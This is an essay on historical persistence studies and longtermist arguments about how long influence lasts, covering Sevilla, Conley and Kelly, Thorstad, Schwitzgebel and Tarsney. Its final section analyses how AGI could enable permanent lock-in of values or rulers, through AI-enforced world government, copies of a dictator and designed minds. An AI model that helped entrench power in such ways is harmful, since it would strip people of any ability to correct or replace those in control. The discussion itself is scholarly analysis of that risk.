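Sevilla (2023), in *Persistence: A Critical Review*, reran analyses from seven papers and concluded that together they provide moderate evidence of lasting causal effects passed from parents to children. He checked whether each sample was large enough, whether the result would hold if the researchers had tested several outcomes and emphasized the strongest, and whether the regression residuals clustered geographically.

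In Sevilla's rough pooled estimate, one standard deviation more exposure to a past event is associated with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in today's outcome. For studies that tried to isolate causes, the estimate is 0.11 standard deviations. By that smaller estimate, if literacy rates across towns had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, towns with one standard deviation more exposure would have literacy rates about one point higher or lower because of the event.

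The causal figure depends almost entirely on two results, because the others are too imprecise to affect the average much. One is Nunn and Wantchekon's finding that Africans whose ancestors suffered more from the slave trade are less trusting. The effect disappears when respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria are excluded, but Sevilla still accepts it because those respondents make up a quarter of the sample. The other result is that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages were more likely to receive a gold medal for resisting the fascists in 1943–45. Sevilla produced the causal estimate for the medals himself and says he is not convinced by it.

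### Why the verdicts differ

Five of Sevilla's seven papers are also among Conley and Kelly's 30. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Past event and present outcome | Sevilla's rating of the correlation | Original p-value | p-value after Conley and Kelly's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| African slave exports and national income | Moderate | 0.003 | 0.24 |
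| African slave exports and trust | Moderate | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Ploughs and women's employment | Weak | below 0.001 | 0.18 |
| The Church, kinship and individualism | Strong | below 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Medieval pogroms and support for the Nazis | Moderate | 0.012 | 0.07 |

Sevilla asked whether each paper contained any result that held up, and he openly picked the results that best withstood his criticism. Conley and Kelly tested one regression per paper, which was not always one Sevilla had picked. In the Church study, for example, Sevilla looked at how long a country had been under the Western Church, while Conley and Kelly looked at how strong its people's kinship ties are.

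They also handled location differently. Sevilla checked whether the leftover errors clustered geographically, and in the Church study they did not. Conley and Kelly removed broad regional patterns before estimating the effect, and this step weakened the Church result most. If the medieval Church did make western Europeans more individualist, flexible controls for location would absorb much of that real effect, because the Church's territory was mostly one continuous region. Without such controls, however, researchers have to assume that nothing else about western Europe explains the difference, even though the region is distinctive in many other ways. With a sample of 85 countries, they can't determine which mistake is worse.

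In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, Voth questions whether the critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real, although he accepts that misattribution and selective reporting are common. He co-wrote two of the 30 studies that Conley and Kelly later examined, one on the pogroms and one on the Inquisition.

Some persistence is obvious without statistics. Most Peruvians speak Spanish because of a conquest in the sixteenth century. Researchers dispute whether history also leaves subtler traces, such as distrust or individualism, that only a regression could detect. Conley and Kelly's caution seems right for any particular study, since a researcher who attributes a specific effect to a specific event must first rule out that the pattern arises only because neighboring places tend to be alike.

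### Jesuit missions in South America

Few persistence studies concern people who were trying to shape the future. One of the closest is *The Mission* (Valencia Caicedo, 2019), which compares municipalities in Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay at different distances from former Jesuit missions. The Jesuits, a Catholic order, ran these missions among the Guaraní people from 1609 until the Spanish king expelled the order in 1767.

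One people lived throughout the area, so older differences between peoples can't explain the result. The Jesuits' expulsion had no obvious connection to where the missions stood, and it ended Jesuit teaching everywhere, so any effect that remains is a legacy of the mission period.

In VoxEU's *Missionaries, human capital transmission, and economic persistence in South America*, Valencia Caicedo reports that where the Jesuits worked, literacy and median years of schooling are still 10–15% higher and incomes are about 10% higher.

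The Jesuits may have picked better land. In a guest post for the World Bank, Valencia Caicedo calculates that unmeasured advantages would have to matter over four times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. He also compares the missions with ones the Jesuits abandoned early and with nearby Franciscan missions. These are good comparisons because missionaries had judged all of those sites worth settling.

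Conley and Kelly retested a regression of literacy on distance to the nearest mission. Distance from a few points changes smoothly across a map, and longitude and latitude alone account for 96% of the variation in distance to a mission. In the original regression, random noise with the same spatial pattern came out significant 58% of the time. After their changes, the p-value rose from 0.024 to 0.51. But they did not retest the original study's comparisons with abandoned and Franciscan missions, so the finding is in doubt but not refuted.

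The Jesuits wanted to convert the Guaraní and keep them in Christian communities under the order's control. Those communities declined after the Jesuits were expelled. Most people in the region are still Catholic, but so are most of their neighbours who never had a Jesuit mission, so the study doesn't show that the missions caused this. If the study's result is right, the lasting influence came from the schooling, which the Jesuits provided deliberately but mainly as a means to their religious ends. They did not plan for their pupils' descendants to do well in manufacturing and services, and Valencia Caicedo told the University of British Columbia that today's benefit was "a surprising turn of history".

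### Reforms imposed by revolutionary France

French armies occupied much of western Germany after the Revolution. They abolished guilds and the privileges of nobles, and introduced a civil code that treated men as equal before the law. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson, 2011) uses the occupation as a natural experiment, since the French chose territory for military and political reasons, not for its economic prospects.

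"The Consequences of Radical Reform: The French Revolution" compares German states by how long the French occupied them and how far reform went, using the share of people living in towns as a measure of prosperity. Towns grew faster in the occupied areas, especially after 1850. The delay fits the paper's explanation that the reforms removed barriers to new businesses and mattered most once industrial technology arrived.

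The comparison covers only a few states. Several of the occupied areas were also near large coalfields, which would have attracted industry under almost any laws. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French Revolution and German Industrialization*, dispute both how the original study measured reform and its claim that the reforms caused the growth. Neither Sevilla nor Conley and Kelly tested the original study.

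The French intended these legal changes, and some of them lasted. The Rhineland kept the French civil code for nearly a century, even under Prussian rule, until a national German code replaced it in 1900. France also meant to keep the left bank of the Rhine, but lost it in 1814, and Prussia gained most of it a year later. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the reforms partly backfired on France by helping to enrich the state that defeated it in 1871.

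Chinese communists carried out a more drastic reform, trying to eliminate inherited differences in wealth and education. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues used archives and modern surveys to follow families across three generations. The revolutions made people more equal at first. But almost half a century later, after the reform had ended, people whose grandparents had belonged to the old elite earned 16% more than others.

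### The medieval Church's marriage rules

From about the sixth century, the Western Church began to forbid marriage between relatives. By the eleventh century the ban extended, at least officially, to sixth cousins, and in 1215 a Church council cut it back to third cousins. *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad, Beauchamp and Henrich, 2019) argues that these rules broke up clans and left people in small families who had to deal with strangers, and that this is why people in the West are now unusually individualist and less inclined to conform.

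The study measures how many centuries each country's population spent under the Western Church between 500 and 1500. In Sevilla's replication, one standard deviation more exposure is associated with 0.49 standard deviations more of these traits. Among the seven papers, only the link between slave exports and lower national income is as strong. The pattern also appears among children of immigrants who grew up in Europe, when they are compared by their parents' country of origin. The effect on them is 0.12, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because individuals vary more than country averages do. The pattern among these children is some of the best evidence that parents pass the difference on, since the children live under European institutions whatever their ancestry.

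Sevilla considers this the cleanest correlation of the seven but notes that nobody has found a natural experiment to go with it. The claim that the Church caused the difference depends on historical and anthropological arguments. Conley and Kelly's test casts doubt on a later step in the argument, that weaker kinship led to individualism. Controlling only for world region and distance from the equator raised the p-value for that link to 0.039, and the full procedure raised it to 0.28.

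Churchmen opposed cousin marriage because they considered it incest, and some historians suspect that they also hoped for bequests from people without close heirs. They largely succeeded in making it rare in Europe, and it still is. If the theory is correct, this also made Europeans more individualistic, and that was the Church's most important effect on the modern world. The Church neither intended nor foresaw it, many medieval bishops would have been appalled by it, and it may have weakened the Church's own authority.

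### Effects that disappear and return

How strong an effect looks can depend on when researchers measure it. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* describes a study of Greek areas where the German army massacred civilians during the Second World War. Before the Greek debt crisis, German cars sold about as well there as elsewhere. When the crisis set the Greek and German governments against each other, sales fell more in those areas than elsewhere. A researcher who stopped collecting data before the crisis would have concluded that the massacres no longer affected behavior.

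The direction of an effect can also change. Stalin's seizures of grain caused a deadly famine in Ukraine. The communities that suffered most later opposed Moscow more than other communities did when Moscow was weak, early in the Second World War and around the Soviet collapse, and less when it was strong enough to punish them again. The repression had a lasting effect, but later events that Stalin could not have known about determined whether it produced obedience or rebellion.

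Sevilla looked for a pattern in how effects change over time and found none, but a pattern was very unlikely to show up in seven studies of such different subjects.

### Bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam

Studies of wartime bombing suggest that even enormous shocks can fade within decades. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed almost half of their buildings. Davis and Weinstein (2002) followed 114 cities in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* and found that most of those that had shrunk regained their place in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years.

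Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, used American military records to compare 584 Vietnamese districts. Because planners may have chosen unusual targets, Miguel and Roland used each district's distance from the border between North and South Vietnam as an instrument for how heavily it was bombed. They found no lasting damage to local incomes, literacy, infrastructure or population density as of 2002, about 30 years after the heaviest bombing.

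The philosopher David Thorstad cites Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, as evidence of how quickly effects can fade. But a harbour or fertile land survives bombing and draws people back, like the outside pressure that keeps returning an urn to the same share of red balls. The studies are therefore better evidence about destroying buildings than about changing laws or beliefs, where there may be no such pressure to reverse the change.

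A city can regain its old population, however, and still be smaller than it would have been. Suppose a city grows by 2% a year, and a raid sets it back to the size it was ten years earlier. If it then grows at 2% again, it will regain its old size in ten years, but it will always be about 18% smaller than it would have been without the raid (1/1.02¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Davis and Weinstein partly answer this objection by measuring each city's share of Japan's population. A city that was permanently ten years behind would not have regained its share while the others kept growing. Most cities regained theirs, though some took much longer than others. Hiroshima was back to its old size in the 1950s but did not return to its pre-war trend until about 1975.

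Comparing districts can't show whether the war set back all of Japan or all of Vietnam, because a delay that affected every district equally would leave no difference between them. The same is true of any effect that spreads everywhere. After Parliament abolished slavery across most of the British Empire, few colonies still allowed it, so economists have little to compare the rest with. Using a regression, they could easily miss one of the largest deliberate changes in the historical record.

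## Whether influence fades too fast to matter in the distant future

Economists can look for traces of events from centuries ago, but longtermists care about effects thousands or millions of years from now, which nobody can observe. Several philosophers have therefore asked how quickly we should expect effects to fade, and whether enough would remain to matter for decisions today.

### Thorstad's three limits

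In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how many decisions longtermism describes correctly. He doesn't claim that it is always false, but he thinks three things make it rare for the best option to be a "swamping" one, whose expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of any option.

Large lasting effects may be possible but extremely unlikely, a pattern Thorstad calls rapid diminution. Suppose an act's long-term effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance that it saves billions is too small to matter. Thorstad doesn't think the effects of every act follow a bell curve. His evidence that most effects die out comes from persistence studies, such as those of bombed cities. These studies support him less than he suggests,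 because Conley and Kelly found that the data often can't distinguish a large lasting effect from none.

Even when an action's effects might last, the possible gains and losses can largely cancel, which is called washing out. A careless driver might hit the future founder of a world government, but might equally hit the founder's chief opponent. Thorstad thinks we are often almost as ignorant about the long-run effects of deliberate projects. Researchers have checked few forecasts that looked even 20 or 30 years ahead, and those had mixed results. Most professional forecasters refuse to look centuries ahead. An action's overall value is also harder to predict than any single quantity. A charity can estimate how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and what the government provides.

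Thorstad uses a simple model to show how little a noisy forecast should count. Suppose that, before anyone makes a forecast, our best guess of a project's long-run value is zero, and that the true values of such projects have a standard deviation of *σ*. The forecast equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of *ε*. Our best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

*D* = 1 / (1 + *ε*²/*σ*²)

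If the errors are typically 30 times as large as the real differences between projects, *D* is about 1/900, and a forecast of 9,000 lives saved becomes an estimate of ten. At the same ratio but with far higher stakes, a forecast of nine trillion lives saved would still become an estimate of ten billion. Washing out therefore defeats longtermism only where errors grow fast enough to offset the larger stakes.

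Donors can also only choose options that somebody has thought of. Thorstad imagines a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the far future, but the donor can't know who they are. She is choosing among the half a dozen charities she knows about. One of the billions of possible ways to spend the money might have enormous long-term value, but probably none of those six does. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research to find better options. That helps when a few hours of reading would be enough, but no realistic amount of research would identify the seventeen children.

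### The asteroid survey

Thorstad grants that one past decision may have met the longtermist standard. In the 1990s the US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, which cost $70 million and has since mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across.

An asteroid that size hits Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad supposes that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, and that at least 10¹³ people would otherwise live in the future. He concludes that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars per life for the best charities that save lives now.

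The $7 figure appears to leave out the chance that an asteroid hits. With that chance included, the survey protects 10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 expected lives over a century, at about $42,000 each. On Thorstad's lowest estimate of the future population, the survey was therefore less cost-effective than the best charities. At 10¹⁵ future people the cost falls to $420 per life, and some estimates are as high as 10⁵⁵, so his conclusion may well be right. But it depends on a larger future population than he says, and on people being able to prevent the extinction once warned.

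The three limits mostly don't apply to the asteroid survey. Extinction would be permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress already knew what it could fund. Thorstad doubts the same is true of work on engineered pandemics or dangerous AI, where forecasting is much harder and attempts to help may backfire. He cites the effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways to do good, who invested at least $30 million in the AI company OpenAI hoping to make the industry more careful. They lost their places on its board in 2023, and their money may have helped build the systems they feared.

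### Schwitzgebel's washout arguments

Two of Schwitzgebel's three arguments against planning for a billion years ahead hardly depend on history.

One argument from physics is that if the universe lasts forever, even raising a hand disturbs particles that disturb others without end, so almost every act has infinitely many good and bad effects. Their sum is undefined, and even a 0.1% credence in such a universe makes the expected value of any act undefined too. But this is equally a problem for a donor comparing the total effects of two malaria charities. Both she and a longtermist could ignore everything after the last stars burn out, although Schwitzgebel replies that doing so concedes that some effects are too remote to count.

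Schwitzgebel's argument from cluelessness is that we can invent equally plausible stories for almost any conclusion about the far future. For example, suppose a nuclear war now would have a 5% chance of causing extinction, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% a century to 1.9% for the next 10,000 years. The war would raise humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel, who doesn't recommend a war, thinks we have no good way to show that the longtermist's stories are better than this one.

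In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, Chappell (2022) responds to an earlier blog post with the same idea. He thinks a nuclear war would be much more likely to hold civilisation back permanently than to teach it caution. He doubts that a rebuilt civilisation would learn from a disaster in its distant past, because governments were investing little in preventing future pandemics even after two years of COVID-19.

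People sometimes learn from a close call, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But Schwitzgebel's story depends on the lesson lasting 10,000 years, which is the kind of lasting influence he doubts elsewhere. His story is therefore less plausible than the ordinary view that a nuclear war would be bad for humanity's survival.

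Chappell also argues that wealth, knowledge and better institutions should help the far future unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, because they make people better at solving problems. Schwitzgebel answers that they also make people better at destroying themselves, which is why the risk of extinction is plausibly higher now than in the seventeenth century. Chappell accepts this for particular technologies. The exchange is a reason to doubt that economic growth reliably makes humanity safer, but a much weaker reason to doubt that preventing a particular extinction would be good for humanity's future. Schwitzgebel allows that we could reasonably expect the next billion years to go worse if the Earth were destroyed.

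His remaining argument depends more on history, because it concerns how often plans fail. He supposes that the chain of events linking an act to its intended result has a 50% chance of breaking each century, so the chance that it holds for a billion years is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A 50% chance per century is about 0.7% a year, roughly the failure rate of easily amended constitutions, so the assumption is reasonable for human institutions.

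Schwitzgebel also considers a more generous case, in which humanity has a 1% chance of nearly eliminating the risk of extinction and locking in good values within 10,000 years, followed by a 1% chance of failure per million years. Even if humanity succeeds, the result has only a 0.004% chance of lasting another billion years.

But on those generous figures, it has a 99% chance of lasting another million years, so the argument leaves much of the future open to influence. Schwitzgebel says we should stop considering an act's effects somewhere between a thousand and a billion years ahead, and he supports much of what longtermists recommend because it should help over the next thousand years.

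### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works out how much the failure rate matters, using a model in which someone tries to put the world into a better state and hopes it will stay there. The effect lasts until a "nullifying event" makes the act irrelevant, either because the good state ends or because it would by then have come about anyway. For example, if Britain would have abolished slavery 50 years later without the abolitionists, the effect of their campaign would have lasted 50 years.

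If nullifying events happen at a constant rate *r*, the effect lasts 1/*r* years on average. The expected value of the act is

EV = *p* ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

- *p* is how much the act raises the probability that the world is in the better state when the far future begins, which Tarsney puts 1,000 years from now.
- *v*(*t*) is how much better that state is than the alternative, per year, at time *t*.
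- e^(−*rt*) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then.
- The integral adds up every year until the universe, or the solar system, can no longer support life.

If *v* is constant and the end is far away, the act's expected value is roughly *pv*/*r*, so halving the failure rate *r* doubles it. If people settle other stars, *v* eventually grows with the cube of time, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth can then make the act 10,000 times as valuable.

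Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He assumes that the health spending would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. To get a cautious figure for *p*, he supposes that all human labour over the next thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and works out what share of that labour $1 million would buy. This gives *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two in a hundred trillion. The last two columns of the table show the value of the work on extinction as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

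| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Average duration | If people never leave the solar system | If people settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity settles other stars, work to prevent extinction is the better choice as long as the failure rate is below about 0.0135% a year. Without settlement, the rate must be below about one in 80 million a year, which Tarsney considers very demanding. But if $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much value as Earth does now, a rate below 0.6% a year is low enough. The result therefore depends on several guesses, of which Tarsney finds the failure rate the most important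 and the hardest to estimate.

### Estimating very low failure rates

We can learn little from past institutions about the rates that matter most in Tarsney's table. An institution with a yearly failure rate of about 1.2% has a 5% chance of lasting 250 years (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so if one has lasted that long, we can rule out only higher rates at 95% confidence. Institutions with that rate last 84 years on average, so one that has lasted 250 may have been rather lucky.

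Showing that an annual failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million institution-years without a single failure, such as 10,000 institutions of the same kind each lasting 300 years. No record like this exists. Of the 792 national constitutions that Elkins and colleagues counted, 600 had ended by 2006.

An institution's survival also overstates its founder's influence. Suppose the merchant's free school has a 0.2% chance of closing each year, but without her the council would have had a 20% chance each year of opening an equally good one. Either event ends her effect, so it lasts only about five years on average, even if her school survives much longer.

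The lack of data limits sceptics too. The historical record shows that most institutions fail quickly, but it can't show that every institution will. Suppose someone is 99% confident that a vehicle's failure rate is 1% a year, and gives 1% credence to a rate of one in a million. The vehicle's expected duration is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,100 years

About 10,000 of those years come from the case she thinks has only a 1% chance of being true. The next table varies that probability.

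| Credence in a rate of one in a million | Expected duration | Share from the unlikely case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 0% |
| 1 in a million | 101 years | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 years | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 years | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,100 years | 99% |

She should also revise her credence as the vehicle ages. Tarsney points out that when the failure rate is unknown, each year without a failure is evidence that the rate is low. If she chose the vehicle at its founding and it lasts 250 years, her 1% credence should rise to about 11%. If she chose it because it was already 250 years old, its age is much weaker evidence because of survivorship bias.

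Survival isn't useful evidence for distinguishing between very low failure rates. An institution with an annual failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 99.5% chance of lasting 500 years, and one with a rate of one in a million has a 99.95% chance. No historian could tell them apart, although the second would last ten times as long on average. An institution's expected duration therefore depends mostly on possibilities that the historical record can't distinguish.

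### Whether a small credence in very long durations is justified

Tarsney thinks we should give at least a one-in-1,000 chance to humanity settling the stars if it survives the next thousand years. If it does, he would give at least a one-in-1,000 chance to nullifying events occurring at a rate of no more than one in a million a year. Multiplying these minimum chances gives the combined scenario a probability of one in a million. In that scenario, work to prevent extinction is 47 million times as valuable as health spending, so it is about 47 times as valuable in expectation.

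The donor's chance of making the difference in that scenario is about two in 10²⁰. Many people think it is fanatical to let such tiny probabilities decide what we do. Tarsney shares some of this worry, but says how serious it is depends on the other estimates. Someone who thinks that $1 million could cut the risk of extinction by one in ten million, and that a long and stable future in space is more likely than not, would be relying on much larger probabilities.

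In his 2026 essay *Dreaming in millennia*, Wenzlhuemer objects to the arithmetic itself. He compares it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying several factors, most of them unknown. The answer looks precise even though the inputs are guesses. This is a good reason not to trust the figure of 47, but not to put the probability of a very long future at zero, which is also a guess and a much more confident one.

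Extremely small probabilities need justification as well. One of Tarsney's anonymous reviewers suggested that the chance of very fast space travel and vast computers around stars might be as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Schwitzgebel reaches a similar figure by imagining a plan that depends on a thousand independent conditions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being met. But the conditions might not be independent, because a civilisation that had become very stable would probably meet many of them together. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such stability would matter far more than the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance. In the comments on Chappell's post, Schwitzgebel allowed that a credence of about 1% in humanity's long-term survival might be reasonable, though he added that he was still wavering.

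A 1% credence that an ordinary institution has a failure rate of one in a million a year is much harder to defend, because of what we know about how institutions end. A national constitution with that rate would probably have to survive hundreds of thousands of years of wars, coups and changes in what people want from government. Counting survivors can't rule this out. If 1% of the roughly 900 national constitutions had such a low rate, about nine of them would almost certainly still be in force, which is compatible with the record. But anyone who claims that rate needs to explain what would remove those dangers, as some people think advanced AI could. Without an explanation, a 1% credence isn't cautious just because it is small.

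### States that are hard to leave

Longtermists who work on preventing extinction don't need an institution that lasts a million years, because humanity would stay extinct without anyone enforcing it. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, but Tarsney thinks the chance of this is at most one in a million per year. On that assumption, extinction would leave Earth without an intelligent civilisation for at least a million years on average.

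But preventing extinction has a lasting benefit only if people then survive for a long time. At a constant extinction risk of 1% a century, they would last 10,000 years on average. Thorstad argues that if the risk is high and stays high, another catastrophe will probably follow the one we prevented, and if it is low, we will struggle to find a catastrophe to prevent. The longtermist's best answer is that the risk may be high now but fall later, for example once people live around many stars. Tarsney finds that plausible but speculative, since new technologies could bring new dangers and many of today's worst risks were unimaginable a century ago.

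The past is slightly more encouraging about human survival than about institutions. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. By the earlier calculation, that is compatible with a yearly extinction rate of up to about one in 100,000. But nobody would be here to do the calculation if we had died out, and almost all of those years came before nuclear weapons.

Failed bequests and constitutions are therefore weak evidence against trying to prevent extinction. Franklin's plan depended on the managers of his funds following his instructions for two centuries, while deflecting an asteroid requires only that later generations don't destroy themselves. The historical record is stronger evidence against attempts to shape distant institutions and values. Tarsney expects the effects of such attempts to have higher failure rates, because later people can undo a reform, or make it themselves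 if we don't.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but still stops, to argue that influence on institutions and values could last. In Tarsney's terms, a failure rate estimated from history may apply only until the world settles.

This is correct but incomplete. The world as a whole hasn't settled in roughly 5,000 years of recorded history. By the same 95% standard, that is compatible with any yearly chance of settling from zero to about 0.06%. The upper figure would mean a 45% chance that the world settles in the next thousand years. MacAskill thinks the chance is substantial. In his essay for Forethought, he expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. These are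 his judgements about the future, and past failure rates can neither confirm nor refute them.

The roulette wheel analogy addresses the objection that nothing lasts, but not the objection that we can't foresee our effects. A gambler who nudges the wheel may permanently change where the ball stops without knowing which number she has helped. To influence a settled future on purpose, people would have to know which outcomes their acts make more likely, and which of those outcomes are better. Most longtermists think they know both in the case of extinction, but both are much harder to know when choosing a constitution or a set of values meant to last a million years.

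## How advanced AI could remove the causes of past failure

An institution with a failure rate of one in a million a year would need protection from almost everything that has brought down institutions in the past. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman try to explain where that protection could come from. They name four causes that have toppled governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology or social change, and internal rebellion. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a similar list for totalitarian states, which have typically fallen to war, resistance or failed succession plans.

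Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list of causes is complete. They argue that AGI could remove or greatly weaken each one, so the collapse of past states is only weak evidence that future ones must collapse too. They focus on what would be feasible and say little about how likely it is. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

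### Foreign intervention

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

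The proposed remedy is a world government, or something close to one, which would leave no outsiders to interfere. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the technology to run one hasn't existed for long, so the lack of one so far is only weak evidence that one can't exist. AGI might also make agreement easier. Two rival powers could design AI systems that embody a compromise between them and give those systems the weapons to enforce it, so that neither side would have to trust the other's future leaders.

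This remedy assumes that enough of the world wants such an arrangement, or that somebody becomes strong enough to impose it. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that somebody could easily become that strong. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of everyone else. A single world ruler might still reflect on his values or give up power, so his rule would not settle the future at once. But MacAskill thinks such a ruler would be less likely to reflect than people in an open society, since nobody could make him justify his views.

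MacAskill also describes a route to lock-in that needs no dominant power. If defending territory became permanently much easier than attacking it, several states could each keep what they had indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways around them. Once people have invented every important weapon, no new one would end the advantage. He thinks star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case whoever claimed them first could keep them. The race to claim them could also start early, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

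Strong defences would stop invasions, but people could still notice that their neighbours live better. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this kind of comparison did a lot of damage to the Soviet Union.

### Ageing and death

The political scientist Rush wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that every personal dictatorship will one day face a succession crisis, and that the prospect affects the dictator's rule long before the crisis arrives. A successor may also have different goals. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and her half-sister Elizabeth outlawed the Mass soon after inheriting the throne.

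Caplan considers succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts. In chapter extracts published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. He argues that totalitarian regimes have to let future leaders learn about the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, but that what those leaders learn may destroy their faith in the system. He later wrote in Econlib (2010) that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted communists like Gorbachev took over, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and kept power.

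Soviet history only partly supports this. According to an account of the Soviet economy published by the Hoover Institution, leaders from 1930 to 1985 kept choosing the existing system and made only cosmetic reforms. Stalin's death made the regime less brutal, but his successors preserved its economic system for another three decades.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated how much longer rulers would stay in power if they did not age, and described his results in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Using a database of political leaders, he modelled how a ruler's age affects the chance of losing power, then removed that effect. The most authoritarian rulers stay in power for about 12 years on average, and without ageing they would stay about four years longer. Relatively few dictators die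 at home in bed, and Sandberg says most lose power to the ambitious people around them.

Caplan had told the same podcast that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia 65 years after the real Stalin died. If an ageless dictator lasts 16 years on average and the risk is constant, his chance of surviving another 65 years is about 1.5% (0.9375⁶⁵ ≈ 0.015). Stalin's odds were probably better than average because he had already killed most of his rivals, but 80% still looks much too high.

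Sandberg's average is less reassuring about extreme cases. If one ageless dictator in 50 became so secure that his yearly risk of losing power fell to 0.1%, these dictators would rule for 1,000 years on average and raise the average for all dictators by about 20 years. Sandberg's data could hardly reveal such cases, because every ruler in it grew old.

Regimes also tend to outlast their leaders. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) estimates from past changes of regime that half of full autocracies would take more than 69 years to become democracies, and that half of full democracies would last more than 244 years before becoming autocracies. If the rates are constant, the yearly chance of such a change is about 1% for autocracies and 0.3% for democracies. An autocracy that lasts 69 years will usually have survived several changes of ruler.

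*AGI and Lock-in* proposes two ways to overcome ageing. Medicine might stop people ageing, or institutions could rely on AI systems, which don't age. An institution that kept copies of its AI systems in many places wouldn't lose them to accidents or assassins either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

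That would also solve the problem Sandberg found, because no ambitious colleagues would be left, unless the copies turned on one another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a person might want power for itself, and a government of copies of Stalin might be very unstable. They therefore expect newly designed AI systems to serve better than copied humans, if someone can give those systems the right goals.

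### Designed successors and edited minds

MacAskill adds in an essay for Forethought that values could last even if rulers chose to die. Parents and governments have never been able to decide precisely what the next generation will care about. After AGI, most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers could choose what these systems care about. With advanced enough technology, people might be able to do the same for their biological children.

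A dictator who could design the next generation's values wouldn't need informers or prisons, because he could create citizens who sincerely supported him. The same ability could also fix values in a society without a dictator. If moral progress depends on young people forming their own views and replacing their elders, parents might end it unintentionally by all making sure their children shared the morals of the day.

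People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith. A party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone who gave himself both a desire to obey a particular teacher and a desire to keep that desire would not want to undo the change. These choices would affect the long run most if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

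### New technology and social change

The printing press helped Protestantism spread, which did great harm to the Catholic Church that the Church could not have predicted. Much earlier, farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it.

Once a society has made every possible invention, no new one can upset it. Finnveden and colleagues call this stage technological maturity, and MacAskill adds that progress would slow well before then as fewer discoveries remained. He also expects advanced AI to forecast much better than people can, so rulers would make fewer mistakes and could prepare for floods or epidemics.

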